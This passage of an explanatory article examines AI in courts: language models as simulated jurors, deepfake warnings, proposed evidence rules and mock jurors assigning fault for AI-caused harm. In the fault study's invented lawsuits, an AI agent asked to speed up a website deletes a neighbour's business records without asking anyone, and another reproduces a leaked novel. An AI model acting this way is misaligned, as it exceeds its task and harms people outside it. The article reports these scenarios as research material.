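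### Newer models

The models named in these three experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times. Newer research is broader but seldom compares models with people who judged the same forensic evidence. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models act as jurors in simplified criminal trials. Their behaviour was consistent with several findings about human jurors, including that early impressions persist and that a defendant's statement can help or hurt their case. The paper warns that results may change whenever a provider updates a model.

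*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) had groups of models re-enact the jury in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Most of the AI juries never reached a verdict, because the lone dissenter's arguments didn't change the others' minds. Llama-4-Scout came closest to the film. It wasn't the strongest model on standard tests, but it changed its position more easily. A screenplay is a poor record of how juries behave, so the study is better evidence of how readily these models change their positions than of how closely they resemble people.

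Researchers outside the law have tested more directly whether models can predict the results of experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models recover the existence and direction of an effect, but not reliably its size. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, models were unreliable at describing a population's answers but could forecast treatment effects across large collections of experiments. So models, like human mock jurors, seem more reliable for predicting the direction of an effect than for predicting rates. The firearms and sexual assault results show that they can still get an effect wrong in a particular case.

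A lawyer can't judge a simulation's accuracy by how human it sounds. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared how closely simulated answers resembled people's with how accurately the simulations predicted the effects of an intervention. Across countries, the two were almost unrelated, and adjusting the prompts to make answers more realistic could make the predictions less accurate.

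### When the model reasons better than the jurors

A model that judges evidence more accurately may not be better at predicting how people will judge it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as the law requires, but sympathy influenced the judges. Using GPT-4o to predict the judges' decisions would have given the wrong results because it applied the law more faithfully than they did.

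The same problem arises with firearms testimony. GPT-4o convicted about half as often when the testimony used the phrase "consistent with" as when it gave a plain identification, while human mock jurors hardly distinguished the two. A judge who relied on the model would conclude that the restricted wording protects the defendant, though the human experiments suggest that it doesn't. Lawyers and judges run simulations largely to find out where jurors go wrong, which they can't learn from a model that doesn't make the same mistake.

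Telling a model to reason badly may not fix the problem, because it would have to make the same mistakes people make, in the same proportions. Harrington and Stillwell had more success training an open-source model on their participants' answers, which made it considerably more accurate. Researchers would still have to test such a model on kinds of evidence it hadn't seen in training, such as a bullet comparison instead of a confession. Even if it passed, it would have learned to imitate volunteers reading a short case online, who may differ from a real jury in all the ways critics describe.

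## Whether warning jurors is enough or judges must screen AI evidence first

Courts have to decide how to handle AI evidence whether or not mock juries predict real ones well. A judge can let jurors see the evidence and warn them about its weaknesses, or screen it first and exclude what is unreliable. A warning takes little time and leaves the decision with the jury. Screening takes longer, and a judge may mistakenly exclude good evidence, but jurors can't be misled by evidence the judge excludes.

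The best choice may depend on whether the AI produced an analysis, made a recording that nobody claims is real, or made a recording that one side passes off as real. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made recording of something that never happened.

| | Example | What jurors have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| AI analysis, openly offered | An officer testifies that a program matched the defendant's face | How often the program is wrong |
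| Recording openly made or altered by AI | A video in which a dead man appears to speak | What the recording can prove, if anything |
| Suspected fake | A phone video that the defendant calls a deepfake | Whether the events in it happened |

### When people know that a video is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested about as clear a warning as a court could give. The University of Bristol psychologists made a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, appears to admit to taking a bribe. They filmed an actor, then used software to replace his face with another actor's. Before watching, some participants read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

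Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), and explained the rating in their own words. The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake. In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, people who knew about the deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group.

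A second experiment, with 275 Americans, added the genuine footage and a general warning that deepfake videos exist. A third, with 223 people in Britain, used a video generated entirely by AI, in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. The table gives the share of people who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| | No warning | General warning | Told that this video was a deepfake |
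|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, deepfake | not tested | not tested | 53% |
| Second experiment, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Second experiment, genuine video | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Third experiment, deepfake | 88% | not tested | 56% |
| Third experiment, genuine video | 83% | not tested | 79% |

Across the three experiments, 84 of the 159 people who watched a deepfake with a specific warning still relied on it. In the control groups, which couldn't hear the confession, 10% to 12% judged Carter guilty from the video. The warning helped, but it removed only about half of the video's effect on how many people judged him guilty from it in the second experiment, the only one with both a control group and a group that got no warning.

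Some of these people may not have believed the warning. It seemed to come from a social media platform, and many of those who thought the video was fake pointed to visual defects instead of the warning. But among the 52 people in the first experiment who thought the video was a deepfake, 54% still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, half of the 30 who thought so did the same.

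That looks irrational, though some of it may not be. The researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they coded the answers, so a person may have been only fairly sure that the video was fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Carter took a bribe, and an 80% chance that the warning is right. If a genuine video would make him almost certainly guilty and a fake one would leave the 10% unchanged, her estimate should rise to about 28%, which is still well short of guilty.

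Clark and Lewandowsky also concede that they can't rule out that the task itself affected the results. Carter doesn't exist, and some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story and judged him guilty within it. The participants' written explanations gave no hint of this. Still, a juror who knows that a real man could go to prison has less reason to treat the video that way, and the experiment can't show how much less it would influence her.

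### Warnings that spread to genuine evidence

The general warning didn't make people any more likely to think the video they watched was fake, but it lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt even when the footage was genuine. The average fell from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real video. With about 40 people in each group, the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the warning helped people tell the videos apart. Clark and Lewandowsky think the general warning mainly makes people cynical about video, and they advise against using one.

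Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who named a local politician as the driver. Some were warned that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and was likely to be false. The warning lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but those ratings were still clearly higher than in a control group that had seen no video.

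The researchers also tried to make the fake witness less believable. In the first experiment, they gave her an Indian accent instead of a British one, expecting prejudice to count against her. The Indian-accented version was more persuasive, perhaps because British listeners more easily notice flaws in a synthetic voice with a familiar accent. In the second experiment, a narrator introduced her either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction reduced the video's influence, but it didn't make the warning work better. With both the unflattering introduction and the warning, the video still had about half the effect it had with the flattering introduction and no warning.

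If the clip is fake, the woman never spoke, so her honesty has no bearing on whether the politician was driving. The results suggest that many people still judged her as a witness. Spearing and colleagues offer an explanation from research on misinformation, which is that people keep using a retracted claim if nothing else fills the gap it leaves in the story. Here, nobody suggested another driver. If that explanation is right, a defence lawyer who shows that a video is fake may also need to give the jury another account of what happened, although the law doesn't require the defence to supply one.

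People who received the warning also thought the narrator's introduction was less reliable, so warning jurors about one exhibit could make them doubt the testimony that comes with it.

Labels on written messages seem to do even less. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which 92% of participants believed a label saying whether an AI or a person had written a political message, but the label did not change how persuasive the message was. This is less troubling than the video results, because an argument for a policy can be sound whoever wrote it, while a recorded confession is worthless as evidence if the person never spoke.

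In another study that PsyPost reports, fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling toward the politicians had mostly faded by the end of a week, but jurors in a short trial might vote before that happens.

### When people think that a genuine video is fake

A court that worries only about fakes will overlook the risk that jurors reject real evidence. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that the mere existence of deepfakes helps people who have been caught on camera, because they can claim the footage is fake. They called this benefit the liar's dividend.

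Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested the effect of calling a genuine video a deepfake on 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring during a speech, with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a made-up response in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

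People who read the false deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think the footage was manipulated. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), their average ratings were 5.21 and 4.12, compared with 4.09 and 3.32 after the apology. So for one of the politicians, people were on average undecided about whether genuine footage was manipulated, even after reading an apology for it.

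The experiment compared claiming that a video was a deepfake with apologizing for it, which makes the benefit of the claim look larger than it would be in court. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so almost any denial should do better. In the researchers' analysis, only about 0.20 of the 1.22 points by which the deepfake claim raised leadership ratings came through a stronger belief that the video was fake. The rest may reflect lower ratings for confessing. The experiment had no group that read no response, which would be closer to a defendant who stays silent.

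Earlier experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno did include such a group. Grohmann and colleagues report that false claims of misinformation helped politicians when the evidence was a written account of a scandal, but that results for video were inconclusive. Participants may already have seen some of the clips, which would make those clips harder to deny.

Clark and Lewandowsky's results are also mixed. When they falsely told people that the genuine bar footage was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%. The same false warning about the genuine influencer video lowered the share only from 83% to 79%. False warnings can evidently make some people disregard good evidence, though most participants still relied on it.

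Neither set of experiments included an opposing lawyer who could prove that the footage was real. A prosecutor could call the person who filmed it or show that the file came straight from a security camera.

### A dead man's forgiveness in *State v. Horcasitas*

In the most revealing court case so far, the AI material was shown to a judge instead of a jury. A man named Horcasitas shot and killed another driver, Pelkey, during a confrontation at a traffic light in Arizona. The jury rejected his claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI recreation of him, with his face and voice, expressed forgiveness. WOKV, an American radio station, reported that Pelkey's sister had written the script.

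Nobody hid that the video was artificial. The judge, Todd Lang, told the family "I loved that AI" and said he had heard the forgiveness and felt it was genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, one year more than prosecutors had asked for.

On appeal, Horcasitas argued that the recreation gave imagined words undeserved authority. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to the sister and no different from other videos at such hearings, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered resentencing.

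Brown (2026) summarises the reasoning in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*. The real footage in the video was acceptable, but the synthetic part wasn't reliable enough because it presented what the sister imagined as if it came from her brother. Telling the court that AI had made it didn't solve that problem.

If Pelkey's sister had read the same script as a letter of her own, the judge would have learned what he learned from the video, that she believed her brother would forgive. The AI added only the appearance that Pelkey himself had said so, and the judge seems to have relied on that appearance. Similarly, people in the Bristol experiments knew that the man on screen had never spoken and still treated his words as evidence.

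One case can't show how strongly the video affected the judge. He may have acted more out of kindness to a grieving family than because the video persuaded him. CBS News reported that nearly 50 letters from family and friends carried a similar message, so the forgiveness would have reached him without AI. The appeal court couldn't work out how the video had changed the sentence. One would expect a plea for forgiveness to shorten a sentence, yet the judge gave a longer one than prosecutors requested. The appeal court found the hearing unfair because the judge had relied on unreliable material, not because it could show that Horcasitas got extra time.

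Horcasitas's lawyer said he had received no advance notice of the video, and he didn't object at the hearing. Because he didn't object, the appeal court could step in only for a fundamental error, so the ruling is stronger than it would have been after an ordinary objection. If sentencing rules had required notice, the lawyer could have asked the judge to rule on the synthetic part before watching it.

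### An AI analysis with no expert to question

When an expert witness relies on an AI program, the judge can already test the program under Rule 702, the federal reliability test for expert testimony. But Rule 702 may not apply when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. That person isn't offering an expert opinion, but the jury would hear something that sounds like an expert's conclusion, and the defence would have nobody to question about it.

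The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would require such output to meet the same four conditions as expert testimony. It voted eight to one to publish the draft for comment but said that publication created no presumption in favour of the rule, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. After the draft came out in August 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

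The comments disagreed about almost everything, including whether there was a problem to solve yet. A witness at a January 2026 hearing had searched the case law and found no example of anyone offering a generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that this was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right, because many criminal cases end without a published opinion that a search would find.

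According to the legal website LexVisio (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Parties could see an explicit path for AI output without an expert as an invitation to save the expert's fee. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule, arguing that without it parties could use AI to get around the tests that human experts face. Many people thought the draft's term for what it covered, "machine-generated", was too broad.

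In response, the committee rewrote the draft to apply only to artificial intelligence. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice. But at its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish this version either. It wanted to hear from technology experts in the autumn first, partly to learn whether any rule was necessary.

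Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any form of the rule would need more than three years to take effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the October 2026 symposium where the committee planned to revisit the question. Since then, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdens on lawyers and how to define AI.

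### What the two sides assume about jurors

Supporters of Rule 707 fear that jurors will accept a program's answer without questioning it. Experiments partly support this fear. In the Spanish study by Agudo and colleagues, a wrong rating from a fictitious AI pulled lay people away from what seven witnesses had said, even though no expert vouched for the AI. But in Rogers and VanderPlas's bullet experiment, adding a program to an examiner's testimony made no detectable difference to most judgements. There, an examiner and a developer explained the program, a situation Rule 702 already covers. No experiment described so far has compared the same program's result with and without an expert to question, although the rule depends on that comparison.

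Opponents who see no need for a rule must assume that jurors will discount a result nobody in the courtroom can explain, or that judges will exclude it under the existing rules. Jurors may well be wary if the only witness is a technician who can't answer questions about the software. But they might instead blame the technician and still trust the program.

The committee's draft note suggests that a judge who admits the output consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence is subject to error, and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This is good advice but probably a weak safeguard, because the warning is general and would apply equally to a program with a long test record and one with none. A general warning in the Bristol experiments lowered belief in genuine footage, and eyewitness instructions made mock jurors more sceptical without improving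 their judgment.

A judge could more usefully tell jurors the program's measured error rate on cases like the one before them. Jurors often give little weight to numbers, so they may not use the rate well, but it at least differs between good and bad programs.

Following the same logic, the committee says a judge should examine whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the result, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, unless validation studies show a low error rate. The committee therefore accepts, as the black-box studies of fingerprint examiners do, that a good test record can substitute for an explanation. It gives no figure for a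 low error rate, so a court would have to decide how many wrong matches to tolerate.

### Treating a program's output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes another solution in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He agrees that the existing rules mostly work, because they already make experts show that their AI tools are reliable. But no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime.

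If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would apply. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone repeats in court to prove that it is true. A witness usually can't repeat such a statement, because the jury should hear from the person who made it, under oath and open to questions. Bellin proposes widening the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Some AI statements would still be allowed, since the hearsay rule has many exceptions.

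The committee had considered treating AI evidence as hearsay but thought it a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal treats the same fact as grounds for keeping AI output from the jury unless there is some special reason to trust it.

This has a practical advantage over Rule 707 because judges apply the hearsay rule every day and don't need to understand machine learning to see that an officer is repeating something a chatbot told him. It may also work well against casual use, such as when a witness asks a chatbot who was at fault in a crash.

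The hearsay framework seems less suited to a program with a good test record. When a court excludes a neighbour's hearsay, the lawyer can call the neighbour to testify. The lawyer can't call a bullet-matching program, so would need an exception. Many existing exceptions rest on reasons to think a person was sincere, such as having no time to invent a lie, but a program doesn't misidentify a face because it is insincere. Routine computer records might fit an exception for business records more easily. Still, an exception based on the circumstances of a statement could let in a poor program and shut out a good one, whereas under Rule 707 the judge would consider directly how often the program is wrong. Bellin, however, calls the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to sorting AI evidence.

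### Challenging a recording as a fake

The legal question about a suspected deepfake is authenticity, meaning whether the item is what the side offering it says it is. Under Federal Rule 901, the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine, such as testimony from a witness who recognises the scene. The jurors then decide whether it is. That worked when faking a convincing video was expensive, but a witness may now sincerely recognise a voice that a program has imitated.

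The committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) that would raise the standard for authenticating evidence in two steps. Three law scholars, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, have proposed a variation, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

| | What the challenger must show first | What the side offering the recording must show |
|---|---|---|
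| Rule 901 now | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it | That it is more likely than not genuine |
| Wang, Cerrone and Sevier | A specific reason to believe that AI made or materially altered it | That it is more likely than not genuine |

The first step exists because of the liar's dividend. Without that step, any defendant could force the prosecution to prove every video authentic just by saying "deepfake". Grohmann and colleagues' results suggest that a bare accusation might also affect jurors, so it makes sense to deal with it before trial, as the draft's notice requirement is meant to ensure.

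The draft leaves unclear how a real victim of a fake would get past that step. A company can hire a specialist to examine the file, but a defendant with an overworked public defender may have only his own word that he was never in that bar. The committee hasn't said whether a sworn denial would be enough. Wang and colleagues' lower threshold would help him, but it would also lead to more challenges to genuine recordings.

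Judges can also stop lawyers from casting doubt on recordings in general. The committee's draft note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court approved a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York overturned a verdict after a defence lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Under these rulings, which apply to deepfake claims too, a lawyer may attack a particular recording with evidence but may not suggest that jurors can't trust any recording.

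In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish Rule 901(c), mainly because few judges had dealt with a challenge to deepfake evidence. It plans to keep the rule ready in case courts need it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 judges in a Federal Judicial Center survey had dealt with such a challenge. It also reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could become a serious problem for US courts.

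Fifteen of the 931 judges surveyed (1.6%) reported disputes over whether evidence was a deepfake. This figure misses fakes that nobody questioned, so it becomes a worse guide to how many there are as fakes become more convincing. It is better evidence that defendants rarely exploit the liar's dividend by calling genuine evidence fake, since every such claim would produce a dispute.

### Whether judges would do better

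All of these proposals give judges more work, so they help only if judges can do it. The research on how well judges evaluate science is not encouraging. In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations of psychological science*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave Florida judges a harassment case that included an expert's research, and they varied the quality of the research. The judges were no more likely to admit a sound study than a flawed one, and peer review did not affect their decisions. For *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges. Most agreed that judges should screen expert evidence, but only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates.

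Both studies are about 25 years old, and judges have had more training since. But the account in Judicature showed that many federal judges were still admitting poorly supported expert testimony until the 2023 amendment.

In a newer study, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, whether each of 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text was genuine or AI-made. Overall, participants did slightly but reliably worse than chance, and legal training gave no advantage. They tended to accept fake images and audio as real and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. They were most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately.

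The finding about genuine video seems to conflict with the Bristol experiments, in which most people believed unlabelled footage. Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. People asked to sort clips into real and fake expect to find fakes, while the Bristol participants who got no warning had no reason to look for any. A judge ruling on a deepfake challenge is closer to the person sorting clips, and may be inclined to mistake a real video for a fake. Screening by eye could therefore exclude real videos and benefit some people who falsely call them fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

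But a judge can do more than look at the evidence. Before the trial, the judge has time to order the original file, trace who has handled it since it was recorded, and appoint an expert to examine it. Wang and colleagues want courts to take these steps routinely and not let any single detection tool decide the matter. Their test shows that judges need this help but doesn't measure how well they would do with it. Kovera and McAuliff's judges also read only a written description and didn't hear from a critic of the research. An experiment that gave judges and mock jurors the same disputed video, with and without a forensic report, would show how much of the benefit comes from the judge and how much from the report.

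In a jury trial, even an average judge who recognizes that a video is unreliable can exclude it before the jurors see it, so nobody has to rely on a warning. This protection doesn't exist in a trial without a jury or at a sentencing hearing like Horcasitas's. There, a judge who rules that a video confession is fake has already watched it, and must try to reach a decision as if she hadn't.

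## How jurors assign fault when an AI system causes harm

Some lawsuits concern an AI system's own behaviour rather than evidence it provides about what somebody else did. If a chatbot leaks a manuscript or an AI agent deletes a shop's records, the victim may sue the company that built the system, the company that offers it to the public (the deployer) or the person who was using it. Jurors then decide whether each defendant and the victim took enough care, and often divide the fault in percentages.

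Jurors can't assign any of the fault to the AI system itself. In American law it isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it can't pay compensation. People sometimes blame the AI anyway, and a real verdict doesn't show what jurors did with that blame.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how 199 American mock jurors assign fault when an AI system causes harm. The jurors were recruited online, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. They were first taught that someone is legally at fault if a careful person would have acted differently, if that would probably have prevented the harm, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each juror then judged two of four invented lawsuits, each over a $100,000 loss, in three phases.

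In the first phase, participants could divide fault among the victim, the deployer (which had also built the system), the user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two lawsuits.

| Lawsuit | What happened | Judgements that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to trick her husband | 15.6% |
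| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor, and a fast that his friend suggested put him in hospital | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduced excerpts for strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | An AI told to fix a restaurant's slow website deleted a neighbour's business records from a shared server | 37.1% |

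People mostly blamed the AI where it had clearly contributed to the harm. Its contribution was less clear in the kidnapping case, where the scammer may have used a recording made with ordinary software, and in the weight-loss case, where a doctor testified that the AI's diet was safe. In the data-loss case, one participant gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted important records without checking with anyone. Participants who thought the AI systems they use every day can plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI in these cases.

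In the second phase, the researchers told participants that the AI couldn't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again between the other three. The leaked manuscript shows how differently people did this. The author had emailed his novel to friends as an ordinary PDF, although his publisher had suggested view-only links. The editor uploaded it to get feedback written for him, and the company used it to train the AI because he hadn't opted out. Other users retrieved long excerpts and posted them online, and the publisher cancelled a $100,000 deal. Three participants began with identical answers:

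| | Author | Company | Editor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Phase two, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Phase two, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Phase two, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B raised everyone's share in proportion. Participant C gave the author and the editor all 15 of the AI's points and 10 of the company's.

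Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean that the AI's share of the fault goes to the victim or the user. C's answer is leakage by any standard, but whether B's is depends on how the AI's share should have been reassigned. If the company should take all of it, B's answer is also leakage, and blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). If it is fair for the other parties' shares to rise in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%), leaving out two judgements that had put all the fault on the AI.

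The higher figure rests on a view about who ought to answer for an AI, and that view has some legal support. An employer is usually liable for an employee's whole share of fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% at fault. The European Union will hold makers of defective AI products liable without proof of carelessness, for products released from 9 December 2026. No American state has such a rule for AI, though, and a juror who thinks the editor should never have uploaded the file isn't making a mistake by assigning him more of the fault.

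The experiment also had no control group that divided the fault a second time without hearing anything new about the AI, so people might have made some of the same changes anyway.

### How percentages become money

A few percentage points of fault can greatly change how much a victim recovers, because legal rules turn the jury's percentages into compensation. Some of these rules adjust compensation gradually. Comparative negligence reduces it by the victim's own share of fault, so a victim who is 10% at fault can recover at most $90,000 of a $100,000 loss. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share, so if one has no money, the victim doesn't recover that share.

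Under other rules, a small difference in assigned fault can greatly change who pays or how much. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is at fault, even one with 1% of the fault, so a rich defendant may have to pay a poor one's share. Many states have compromises, such as applying joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

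Applying these rules to participants A and C shows what leakage could cost the author if the editor had no money:

| Rule | Author collects, on A's percentages | Author collects, on C's percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability from 51% | $90,000 | $30,000 |
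| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

In the third phase, the researchers taught about a third of participants the two gradual rules and taught the rest one rule with a cliff. Everyone then divided the fault again, with a calculator that showed what each percentage would mean in dollars. The researchers suspected that people would adjust their percentages so that the victim got paid.

Only 10 of 258 judgements under a cliff rule moved from one side of the cliff to the other, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only the gradual rules. Nine of the ten moved in the victim's favour. Across all four cliff rules combined, judgements were 3.9 percentage points more likely to end on the side that helped the victim, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6 points. No single rule had a significant effect.

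The people who did cross a legal threshold usually gave a reason unrelated to money. One participant had assigned the company 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript and the editor 90%. After learning the 51% rule, this person raised the company's share to exactly 51%, which increased the maximum the author could collect from the company from $10,000 to $95,000. The participant explained that the company might have led the editor to believe the file was safe, though nothing in the case suggested this. In the data loss case, another participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his compensation, and called it a "small adjustment".

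The result is most convincing for joint and several liability. In 58 of the 68 judgements under that rule, people started with the company at 0% fault, and in only two of those did they then assign it some fault, which meant it might have to pay. People seem unwilling to invent fault for a company that did nothing wrong. The evidence on contributory negligence is weaker, because only 23% of judgements in that part of the study started with the victim at between 1% and 20% fault, where a small change would have saved the claim. Participants also didn't know whether the user could pay, so they had less reason to make the company pay than a juror who suspects that the user can't.

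Real juries may adjust more. In a 2012 study that Nguyen and colleagues review, Best and Donohue compared states where a victim with 51% of the fault gets nothing with states that have no such bar. Juries in states with the bar were less likely to assign victims more than 50% of the fault. The states may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove the rule was the cause.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect victims when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not in the 23 judgements where blame moved only to the victim.

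### Earlier findings on blaming machines

Studies disagree about whether people blame machines more than humans. Awad and colleagues (2020) described cars in which a person and a machine shared the driving, and found that people blamed the machine less than the person when both made a mistake. Franklin and colleagues (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a person, a group and a robot run by AI roughly equally. The answer seems to depend on what people compare the machine with, and on whether a human could have stepped in.

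People can blame an AI without blaming its maker. Shank and DeSanti (2018) had people read about real AI failures. When the story described a moral violation, people thought the AI had acted more wrongly but didn't think worse of the company, the programmers or the users. That fits the leakage Nguyen and colleagues found, since people who see the AI as the wrongdoer may see no reason to assign its share of the fault to the company. But Lima and colleagues (2023) found that people expected developers to pay more than users for harm caused by a machine.

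Valerie Hans (2000) found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued, so they don't simply blame whoever is richest. Either attitude could affect a case about AI, where the victim has often done something careless.

In the 2026 experiment, the percentages of fault people assigned followed the facts reasonably well. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of parties who had both contributed to the harm by accident. In 84% of pairs, the party with more of an obligation or ability to prevent the harm got at least as much fault as the other. Assigning the same percentages at random would have produced this result in about 58% of pairs.

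But the participants read as settled fact that the company could easily have made its AI ask before deleting files, or that it had no duty to check who owned the data. In a real trial, the two sides' experts would dispute these points, perhaps by arguing over the company's own safety tests. The experiment had no opposing experts, cross-examination or deliberation, so it can't show whether jurors would divide fault as sensibly if they first had to decide which expert to believe.

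### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to assign fault for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 miles per hour, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

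Both sides agreed that McGee should have been watching the road, but they disagreed about whether Autopilot was defective and had helped cause the crash. The victims' main experts were Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, and Mary Cummings, who testified that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. The victims' case below comes largely from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), and Tesla's replies come from its motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025).

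| Question | The victims' side | Tesla's side |
|---|---|---|
| Should Autopilot have worked on that road? | The manual said its steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, and at least two other makers restricted their systems to suitable roads | Only one other car in 2019 did so, and it was designed for hands-free driving |
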